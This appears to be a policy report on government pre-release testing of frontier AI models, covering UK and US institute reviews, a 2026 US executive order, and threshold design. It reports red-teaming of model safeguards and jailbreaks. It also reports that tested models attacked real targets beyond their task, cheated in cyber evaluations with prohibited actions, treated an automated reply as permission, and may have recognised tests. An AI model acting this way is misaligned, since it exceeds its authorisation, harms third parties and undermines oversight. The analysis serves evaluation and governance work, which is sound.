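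The safeguard results were worse. American testers got past Sonnet's protections in most cases using jailbreaks that were already public, and British testers could routinely do the same. Weak safeguards matter less when a model has little dangerous ability, and the institutes noted that other models had the same weakness. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, thought the review raised alarming questions about the state of AI safety, which seems too strong for this model. But the same result would have been alarming for a model that had crossed a biological threshold.

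In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested it during "a limited period of access", but did not specify how many days, and had spent much less than it would cost to pay people to do the same tasks. They expected users to find ways to get more out of the model and to bypass its safeguards more thoroughly.

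AI models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

### From notice to access

An institute can start preparing once the developer tells it a model is coming. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that companies could give notice before training begins. They would share the expected dates, the amount of computation, the expected capabilities, whether the model will approach a risk threshold, and how many weeks outside evaluators will have.

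Early notice gives an institute time to free up staff and build new tests. UK AISI spent five months building the simulated company network it used in late 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If a developer gives notice only when training ends, the institute must therefore rely largely on tests it already has.

The objection to giving notice is that training dates and computing budgets reveal costs and launch plans to rivals. Belfield would let companies share sensitive details only with trusted bodies, such as their home governments. Since most frontier developers are American, Britain and Japan would need terms requiring notice in their own agreements, or a promise from the US government to pass the information on.

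The two sides also need legal terms covering confidentiality, what the institute may test, and who may publish the results. They can negotiate these for each model, which allows for special precautions, or sign a standing agreement, which saves weeks when a launch is close. CAISI uses standing agreements. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, so a change of government can change the terms of a review. The announcement doesn't specify a minimum notice period or who controls publication.

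By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Officials from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security. In the o1 review, cyber specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the model's attempts and gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the tasks were. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

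The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where testers can compare a model's output with secret knowledge of real threats, but the developer may not learn exactly what its model did wrong. Technical methods might reduce some of the secrecy problems on both sides. CAISI is working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

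Next, they have to choose which version of the model to test. Testing an early snapshot leaves time to fix whatever the testers find, but the company may keep training the model afterwards. Testing the final version gives results that apply to the model people will use, but usually leaves less time before launch. The version of o1 that the institutes tested lacked some of its planned safeguards and had trouble using tools, and the institutes acknowledged that a better-optimised version might score higher.

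The same issue affects tests of a model's behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage, but the snapshot often refused to help with the research. A little more training could have changed that before release. It is probably best to run most tests on a snapshot and repeat the most important ones on the final version.

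Testers also need a model without its safeguards, because most thresholds describe a model in that state. Developers now often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards. Testers have not always had this much access. A 2024 forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, rated Anthropic's arrangements below those of Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. By 2025 Anthropic was providing versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

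A model tested without its safeguards can do harm during the review. In a cyber test in summer 2026, UK AISI disabled the models' cyber classifiers and gave the models live internet access to better match the conditions of a human attacker. It intended the models to attack only a simulated network, but did not explicitly tell them how they could use the internet. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions. In a later post, AISI examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had also pursued an attack outside the test, and acknowledged that agents had acted against real people and organisations.

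The institute responded by building new network controls and real-time monitoring to block malicious agents, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Testers still need unprotected models to judge whether one has crossed a threshold. But a developer can fairly refuse access to an institute that can't contain the model, so a government that wants deep access has to pay for a secure place to test it.

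### Testing the model and its safeguards

Testers have access to the model for only a short time, which they have to divide between elicitation (getting the model to show its full abilities) and running more tests. In the Sonnet review, they tuned their software mainly to Anthropic's models. This made them less likely to miss a dangerous improvement in the new model, but the tuning alone could also have made Sonnet look better than its rivals. Overestimating a model is the safer error when deciding whether it needs more scrutiny, though it would be unfair in a ranking of products.

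Institutes also decide whether to use public tests, private tests or both. Anyone can repeat a public test, but developers may have trained their models on the answers. A private test avoids that problem, but outsiders have to trust the institute's scoring. In 2024 the British institute used both, with 15 public cyber challenges and 32 private ones.

Reviewers have to check how the model got its score. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported in July that every model UK AISI had tested sometimes tried to cheat in the institute's cyber evaluations by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. Cheating can invalidate a capability score, but it also shows how the model behaves when a rule prevents it from reaching its goal.

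Safeguards need separate tests, because reviewers can't infer much about what a model can do without a company's filters from how strong those filters are. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, models without certain safeguards, and access to the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users' requests. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would look for a way past the safeguards, OpenAI would strengthen them, and UK AISI would try again.

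UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in this way. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), by the end, getting past the whole system took sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, but thinks it would probably have noticed and banned an ordinary user who tried the same thing.

Testers who can see how the filters work may find a way past them that an outsider could not. If they find none, that is much stronger evidence of safety than a failed attempt by someone with only a customer's account. An institute with enough time could first use inside access to find as many flaws as possible, then check which of them an outsider could exploit.

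### Findings, fixes and the decision to release

Testers can report each problem as they find it, which gets it fixed sooner, or hold their findings for a final report, which gives ministers a clear account of the model at one point in time. The case for reporting security flaws immediately is very strong.

In July 2025, CAISI studied an early version of ChatGPT agent and then attacked the released one. It found two flaws that, under certain circumstances, could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but it later developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

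CAISI found this attack while testing a product that was already on sale. Early access helped its staff understand the system, but they would probably have missed the attack if their review had ended on launch day.

A fix also needs retesting, since closing one route may leave similar ones open. After government testers found a universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. A redesign gives better protection but makes earlier test results less relevant, so retesting only the original attack would not be enough.

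Under the voluntary agreements, the developer then decides whether to release the model. This can help testers, because a company may share its weak prototypes more freely with an institute that can't use them to block a launch. But the arrangement also lets the company weigh a danger to other people against its own revenue. If a separate regulator had the power to delay a release, as the Commons committee proposed for Britain, the institute could preserve some of that openness by continuing to work with developers on early versions.

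The institute may publish its results in full, in summary or not at all. Detailed biology findings could help an attacker, and a published test is harder to reuse. But without publication, other governments can't check whether the developer acted on what it learned. An institute could publish whether the model crossed the threshold, which version it tested, how many days it had, and which safeguards were off, without releasing dangerous answers or test questions.

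Monitoring should continue after release because users find new techniques and developers add new tools. The institutes said in 2024 that they could reach firmer conclusions by watching a released model under realistic conditions, and CAISI's agreements allow for testing after release. OpenAI likewise considers continuing collaboration more valuable than one-off reviews. Collaboration is probably better for finding flaws, but it also suits a developer because it can continue without anyone ever telling the developer not to launch.

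### UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. In one evaluation, it gave the model a security task in a simulated environment, with the cyber classifiers off, and checked whether the model would stay within the task's limits. Astra completed an attack on software outside those limits in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

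Unclear instructions may explain some of these attacks, but not all. When UK AISI explicitly limited the task to a list of local systems, Astra still sometimes completed an attack on a target on the simulated internet. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

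The main limitation, according to UK AISI, is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation. A model that thinks no real person can be harmed may attack more readily, while one that suspects a test may behave better than usual, so the true rate could be lower or higher than 29.2%. The institute concluded, partly from real incidents, that Astra might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. It also noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks.

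OpenAI's system card, however, had described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket. Socket accepts that Astra behaved better in the settings OpenAI tested, but says this doesn't show that it behaves reliably everywhere.

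The two results are compatible because most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anything, whereas UK AISI designed its test around behaviour seen in earlier incidents. A model could improve on ordinary work and still become more dangerous in the rare cases where an attack helps it succeed. An outside review is most useful when it covers cases that barely affect the developer's average.

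But this finding would not clearly have crossed any of the biological or cyber thresholds described so far. Those thresholds concern how a model could help someone who wants to cause harm, whereas Astra did something nobody had asked for. The Seoul ministers had mentioned a model's "propensity" to evade oversight, but no government had set a rate of misbehaviour at which it would object.

On 1 December, UK AISI reported the results of a later capability test. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated company network that the institute had spent five months building. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every attempt it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed each time.

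The network was harder than UK AISI's earlier simulations because nobody had deliberately built a route through it. But it had no human defenders, some of its protections were off, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than intended (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). UK AISI also thought more money, better software or human guidance could improve the models' results. The test shows that the newer models are far more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't measure how often they would succeed against a well-defended company.

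### Signs that a review has failed

The simplest failure is that testers get the model too late. Anyone can detect this if the institute publishes the dates access began and ended, but the 2024 reports left them out. Short access is becoming a bigger problem as models take on longer tasks. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run against the simulated network lasted 42.6 hours, so ten such runs in a row would take about 18 days. Testers can do several runs at once but can't shorten any of them, and an error like the one in the network's set-up may force them to start again.

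A review can also cover a different version of the model from the one released. OpenAI told reporters that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the released version had stricter cyber safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The stricter safeguards affect what a customer can do with the product, but not what someone who stole the model's weights could do. If the company had also trained the model further after the test, the capability result might be out of date too. To expose such changes, an institute could record the exact version it tested and ask the developer to confirm in writing what had changed by launch.

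When an institute publishes nothing about a test, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing or something serious. One sign of unpublished findings is a gap between the number of reviews an institute has completed and the number it has published. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, but that total doesn't show how many models raised concerns or how many of those concerns the developers addressed. Findings that are published may appear only after the model's release. The joint reports of 2024 appeared 28 days after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's, and GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks when UK AISI reported its results.

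The institutes have no power to delay a release, which becomes apparent only when they find a serious problem. In 2024 they told Anthropic before launch that they could routinely get past Sonnet's safeguards, and Anthropic released the model. That was defensible given the model's modest abilities. In the cases described here, government findings led to fixes and redesigns, but there is no public sign that any of them postponed a launch. This is only weak evidence that reviews don't affect timing, because developers may have delayed some releases without announcing it. Still, if reviews had stopped dangerous releases, an example should eventually become public.

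### What reviews cost developers

Computing is a small part of the cost, at least in cyber tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against the simulated network cost $168, so 12 runs would cost about $2,000. Skilled engineers' time costs much more. OpenAI built special configurations for UK AISI, and Anthropic was in daily contact with government testers at critical stages. A smaller developer might struggle to do either, so an institute that reviewed small companies would have to do more of this work itself.

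Developers also have good reason to want secrecy. They may have to share unprotected models, details of their safeguards and lists of known weaknesses, any of which would be valuable to a thief. Each additional institute that holds this material adds to the risk of a leak. This favours testing on the developer's own systems where possible, although the institute then depends on the developer to keep its private test questions secret.

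Belfield argues that early notice should add little work, since companies already hold the relevant information and a training run costs far more than the paperwork. Notice could also speed up a review by letting institutes plan for it. This is a persuasive case for notice, but it doesn't answer the objection that a company waiting for a review with a finished model loses sales each week and may see a rival without a review launch first. A common review period for all frontier developers would remove much of that disadvantage, which a voluntary agreement with one company can't do.

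Duplicate reviews add to the delay. OpenAI wants the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems, arguing that no American state can fully match federal expertise, resources and access. The same argument supports sharing work between countries. The British and American institutes still share some work, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But Britain would need its own access when an American finding is classified or when the two governments disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

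Most of a review need not delay the launch. While still finishing the model, the company in the running example could give testers a snapshot and its data from the novice trial. The testers could check that data and spend most of their time attacking the safeguards, which nobody outside the company has tried to break. Only the repeat tests on the final version would have to delay the release, unless the testers found something that needed fixing.

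## The US threshold of 2026 and its effect on British testing

The British and American institutes have mostly reviewed models because developers agreed to it, not because a model had crossed a government threshold. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered the creation of a US threshold that would trigger a review, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The threshold is secret and covers cyberattacks, not biology. Less than four months later, the White House was asking American developers to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had examined them.

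### What Section 3 provides

Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to work out which models the government should review and how. To choose the models, they were to build a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency and others.

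The review is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help the government choose them. The order does not define the term, but the stated purpose is to protect critical infrastructure.

If a company releases its model in stages, the order's wording puts the 30-day review period before release to trusted partners, not just before public release, as many accounts describe it. The order does not provide for any verdict when the 30 days end, so the threshold is a trigger for review rather than a red line.

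Under Section 3(c), Section 3 can't be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore can't base a licensing requirement on Section 3, but they keep any powers they have under other laws. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president couldn't have created a permit system by this order anyway, because he would have needed authority from an existing or new statute, and that the courts would quickly have stopped an attempt without it.

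The benchmark covers only cyber capability, so the company in the running example could have a model that helps novices make a biological weapon and still fall outside the order. A leading general-purpose model is probably strong in both fields, so a cyber threshold may catch many of the models that matter for biology. But it would miss a specialised biology model, which President Biden's 2023 order covered with a separate, lower compute threshold. Reviewers who receive a model because of its hacking ability also have no instruction in Section 3 to test anything else.

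### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework around the 1 August deadline. On 4 August they presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Three unnamed sources told Axios that the White House did not intend to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). Companies had commented on a draft, but those at the meeting could not scan or photograph the final document and are largely relying on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*.

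Almost everything the public knows about the contents therefore comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. Nolan had her own source but also drew on earlier reports, so the similarity of the accounts only partly confirms them.

According to the sources in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, a covered model has state-of-the-art capabilities, presents national-security risks and is closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights to itself. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national-security risk. One source said the government is in effect trusting companies to know when they are making a frontier model.

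This is odd, because the order calls for a measured benchmark. Perhaps companies use the loose description to decide which models to bring in, and the NSA then uses its benchmark to decide which of those to designate. If so, a company could stay outside the process by deciding that its model is not state of the art, and the NSA would never test it.

The reported conditions for handling a model are stricter. The government would keep it in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and officials from several offices would take part in the review. Employees would have limited access during the 30 days. Axios does not specify whose employees, but Nolan takes the phrase to mean the developer's staff. If she is right, the framework addresses the danger of companies using their models internally before release, which most proposals overlook. An unreleased OpenAI model was partly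 behind that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The rule would also make a review much more burdensome, because the developer could lose the use of its best model for up to a month.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which leaves little time to fix whatever a review finds.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. One practical reason is that the government can't lock away a model that is already public. Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also seem unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review. But an American company could avoid the review by publishing its weights, the one kind of release it can't reverse. Some open developers told Nolan that the exclusion may lead customers to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, and others don't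 know whether they could submit a model.

The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unknown which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It seems that by early December the framework had not been published and no designation had been announced. GPT-6 Astra is an obvious candidate for designation because OpenAI rated the model Critical for cyber capability, but the NSA could designate a model without telling the public.

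On 29 September, six technology companies signed a one-page accord with Trump, promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the controls cover biological and chemical threats as well as cyberattacks. The accord therefore covers the biological threats that Section 3 leaves out, but the companies do the monitoring. The White House has also added an interagency "Super Intelligence Force", which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in early February 2027.

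### Whether a developer can refuse

About ten days after Trump signed the order, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, which was already on sale. Fable 5 was the public version of Claude Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. Officials barred foreigners from using either model, in what the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called a "chaotic federal ban". Anthropic suspended access, presumably in part because it could not quickly sort its users by nationality.

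Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the government had lifted the restrictions by 30 June. Anthropic could then release Fable 5 widely, but it restored Mythos 5 only to a limited group of approved American organisations.

The government used export law rather than the executive order. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving certain controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if the person is in the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that this rule fits chatbots poorly. A foreign subscriber might one day ask a question that produces controlled information, but the answer doesn't exist yet, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access is not a release.

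Officials could instead have tried to add the model to the department's list of controlled items. But the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. The government may therefore have lacked a sound legal basis for stopping Fable 5, though no court seems to have ruled on the question.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the government's action a "standardless export letter" based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a blacklisting. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that month that the government should be able to block a model that third parties find unacceptably risky, but with protections against political favouritism, which Anthropic did not have in the Fable 5 case.

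OpenAI was treated less harshly. On 26 June it confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. The administration had pressured it to do so, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The arrangement closely resembles the order's plan for trusted partners, but OpenAI confirmed it more than a month before officials presented the framework.

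Critics with different politics conclude that the system is voluntary only in name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the two cases as confirmation of its earlier warning that the order would make approval compulsory in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches a similar conclusion from the left. However, both cases came before the framework existed, so neither shows what happens to a company that declines a review under it, and no developer has publicly declined one.

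But developers can infer that refusing a review is risky, even without seeing a refusal punished. The government stopped Fable 5 within days, without a published standard. The suspension lasted two to three weeks, less than a full 30-day review, but it interrupted a product that customers were already using. Although the legal argument is weak, a company could win its case months after a rival had taken its customers. The review is therefore voluntary in law but risky to refuse for a leading developer of closed models, while many smaller companies may never be invited to one.

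The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful. It reads Section 3(c) as ruling out a drug-style approval agency for AI, but sees the government benchmark as the foundation a workable mandatory system would need. The order does seem to have that potential, because a law could attach a duty to the same threshold, and developers would then know what happens above it and how to appeal. At present they face what Axios' *AI+ Government* described in June as case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

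### Secrecy, speed and outside checks

Parts of the benchmark should stay secret. Developers could exploit published test questions, and realistic questions might reveal unfixed weaknesses in real systems. The NSA can also draw on classified knowledge of foreign hackers.

The other advantage is speed. American officials had a framework in about two months, while the Seoul signatories had nearly nine months and missed their deadline. The NSA can presumably also change a secret threshold without a public consultation, which helps when new models arrive every few weeks.

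None of this requires the government to hide the definition of a covered model, the steps of a review or the criteria for choosing trusted partners. A small company that has never seen the framework can't tell whether its next model might be covered, so it can't plan for a 30-day wait or argue for a different threshold. Its largest competitors commented on the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, said that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it.

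The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA director's dual role in setting the standard and deciding which models meet it. No outside body with technical expertise would catch an error. If the benchmark omits an important kind of attack, no model's results will reflect it, and nothing else in the process will reveal the omission.

The NSA may also have a conflict of interest. In a separate memorandum on 5 June, Trump directed the national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The NSA, which judges whether a model is too good at hacking, is therefore among the agencies that want to use it, so it might be reluctant to object to a useful model, or keen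 to keep one from other countries for longer than safety requires.

The Congressional Research Service also warns that developers may decline to take part, that officials may define covered models too narrowly, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would create an attractive target for hackers.

The Federation of American Scientists would bring in federally funded research and development centres to check the NSA's work. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do research for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Since their contracts restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would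 still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for government use.

This would address technical error well, though it would take some time and money. It would do less about the conflict of interest, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate the assessors, and several of them already work for the agencies that run the benchmark. The centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. Because the second assessment would also be secret, neither the public nor a foreign government could use it to check the first.

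The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what each organisation does. The proposal is mainly aimed at critical infrastructure, but published criteria could also settle whether an allied government's testers qualify. Representative Lori Trahan would go further and move oversight of frontier models to a civilian framework through a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act. Civilian officials could explain their decisions more openly, though they would still need the NSA's knowledge to judge the most serious attacks.

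### How Britain lost early access and regained some of it

The order does not mention foreign governments. In August, Axios could not establish whether any of them would count as trusted partners, and the British government did not respond to its questions.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without giving it to UK AISI. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Like Kelly, Ruberry (2026) presented the institute's lack of access as Anthropic's decision in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

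Anthropic's announcement suggests that the US government had some part in limiting access to the model. The company said that only a set of American organisations had the model, and that it was coordinating with the government to include more domestic and international partners. Henry de Zoete, who runs the British institute, wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had not given the institute an explanation.

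On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had made a broader request, asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said that the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model.

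The request closely matches the sequence in Section 3. If UK AISI counts as a trusted partner, the order already gives the US government up to 30 days with a covered model before UK AISI receives it. But the official's claim about every model is hard to assess. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, so either US agencies finished early enough to leave UK AISI some time, or the policy was less consistent than he suggested.

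If Americans need time to fix their systems before a powerful hacking model spreads, as the official said, so do the British, who use much of the same software. In the weeks when UK AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1, American organisations could use the model to look for flaws, while British testers could not study what it might do to British networks.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed that developers could now give the British early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The next day, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that his government had worked to retain access to the most powerful models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he had lobbied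 for the change himself. Neither government has published the terms, so it is unclear whether US agencies still go first.

The table shows what is publicly known about individual models.

| Model | Timing | UK AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Released 1 September | None before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | Released in early September | Tested before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Released 22 September | In doubt because of the White House request |
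| Gemini 4 Argon | Under test by 12 October | Confirmed by the minister |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Released in mid-November | Tested from 10 to 13 November, before release |

OpenAI has therefore resumed giving pre-release access. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that UK AISI had a pre-release version of the model for four days, about a week before launch, to run that test. This was enough time only because the test was ready when the model arrived.

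There is no public evidence that Anthropic has resumed giving UK AISI its models before release. The two published a joint review on 23 October, which shows they still work together, but it concerned Mythos 5's behaviour in a July test and doesn't show that the institute has seen a newer model. UK AISI plans to run its new cyber test on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), though it could do so after their release.

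"When you're reliant on someone else's technology," Narayan told Bloomberg, "you have to be clear-eyed" about how long the arrangement might last. Britain had lost access through a request that required no new law and broke no agreement, and Washington could make the same request again.

### What governments would need to rely on one another's reviews

If Britain, the United States and Japan agreed that a model above a certain cyber capability should be reviewed in all three countries, the autumn's events suggest they would first have to settle four things.

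To share a threshold, the American and British governments would need common tests, or at least a way to compare different ones. This is easier when the threshold is public. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical under its published framework, so UK AISI could say that its own results supported the rating. It can't publicly do the same for the American threshold, which is secret. The two governments could still run both benchmarks on a few older models and compare which models each benchmark flags. They would learn how well the tests agree without exchanging the questions.

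Britain can start its own review when the NSA reports that a model has crossed the threshold, even if it doesn't fully trust the test, because a mistaken result would at worst waste some testing time. But if the NSA reports that a model is below the threshold, Britain has to trust the test before it can safely skip a review. A sensible first agreement would therefore have each country act on another's positive result but allow it to check a negative one.

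In an invented example, each country's test misses 20% of the models above the threshold and wrongly flags 10% of those below it, and the two tests err independently. If a positive result from either country starts a review, the tests together miss only 4% of the models above the threshold (0.2 × 0.2) and wrongly flag 19% of the others (1 − 0.9²). If both results must be positive, they miss 36% and wrongly flag 1%. False alarms do fairly little harm when they only trigger a review, so the first rule is better. The real gain from a second test would be smaller, because both tests may miss the same models, especially if a model recognises both as tests.

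Security clearance is easiest to arrange between Britain and the United States, which already share intelligence as members of the Five Eyes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of its signals-intelligence agency, reviewed the design of UK AISI's latest cyber test, so the institute already has a route to people who handle classified material. But clearance alone did not protect British access in September, because the White House wanted to decide who received the models and when, regardless of whether British testers could keep secrets.

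Governments also need permission to share results. The order allows officials to share the benchmark's assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate" and doesn't mention other governments. The confidentiality terms that protect a developer during a US review could also prevent officials from telling the British government what they found. Each agreement with a developer could therefore name the foreign institutes that may receive the findings. A short notice with the threshold result and the test conditions would often be enough.

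The September dispute was mostly about the order of access. If each of the three governments took 30 days and waited for the previous one to finish, a developer would lose 90 days and have a strong reason to leave out the second and third reviews. Parallel reviews would take 30 days in total. The United States could reasonably ask for a head start when its testers find a flaw in American systems that needs urgent repair, but the head start should have a fixed limit, such as ten days, so that this precaution can't delay the other reviews indefinitely. The agreement should also require notice before a government suspends another's access, since UK AISI can't plan tests of a model it may not receive.

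American officials may ask why they should accept any limit, since the leading developers are American and Washington can control access without one. One reason is that British testing produces findings that are useful to the United States. UK AISI found, for example, that Astra would attack targets outside its task, and the American government would lose findings like that if it kept models from British testers.

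On the public record, Japan has less bargaining power and less access than Britain. De Zoete's letter implies that Japan's institute did not have Mythos 5.1 before release either, since no organisation outside the United States did. The reports of the October reversal mention only Britain. There is no public statement on whether Japan can receive new models early, whether it counts as a trusted partner, or whether American officials share their review results with it.

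Until that changes, Japanese officials will depend mostly on what others publish. They could learn a fair amount from UK AISI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, but it came out after the launch, too late for them to ask OpenAI to wait.

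## Why thresholds shift and how to keep them usable

If British, American and Japanese officials did agree on a threshold, they would have to keep it useful as models improved. A threshold can fail without anyone changing its wording, because the tools people already have get better or because every new model passes the test. Governments or developers may also rewrite the rule, and the danger may arise before the stage they chose for the review.

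### When the baseline moves

If officials count last year's models among the things people already have, each new model's uplift can stay small however capable the models become.

The section on wording used an invented case in which biological attacks were expected to kill 100 people a year and a government let a new model add at most 50 deaths a year. Suppose developers now release five models, each raising attackers' chance of success by 20% compared with the one before.

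| Release | Expected deaths a year | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 144 | 24 | 44 |
| 3 | 173 | 29 | 73 |
| 4 | 207 | 35 | 107 |
| 5 | 249 | 41 | 149 |

Each release stays within the limit if officials treat the earlier models as already available. But the five releases together multiply the risk by about 2.5 (1.2⁵) and add 149 deaths a year, three times what the government meant to allow. If officials measure from the risk before the first release, the third release pushes the total increase over the limit.

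The developer of the third model could fairly complain about that, because its model adds 29 deaths, hardly more than the 24 that officials had just accepted from a competitor. A cumulative limit gives most of the allowance to whoever releases first. There is also a good argument for using the moving baseline in release decisions, because once anyone can download the fourth model, blocking the fifth prevents 41 deaths a year, not 149.

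That argument depends on what attackers can really get. A closed model with working filters gives them less help than a model whose weights they have downloaded, so officials shouldn't count the closed model as available just because it is on sale.

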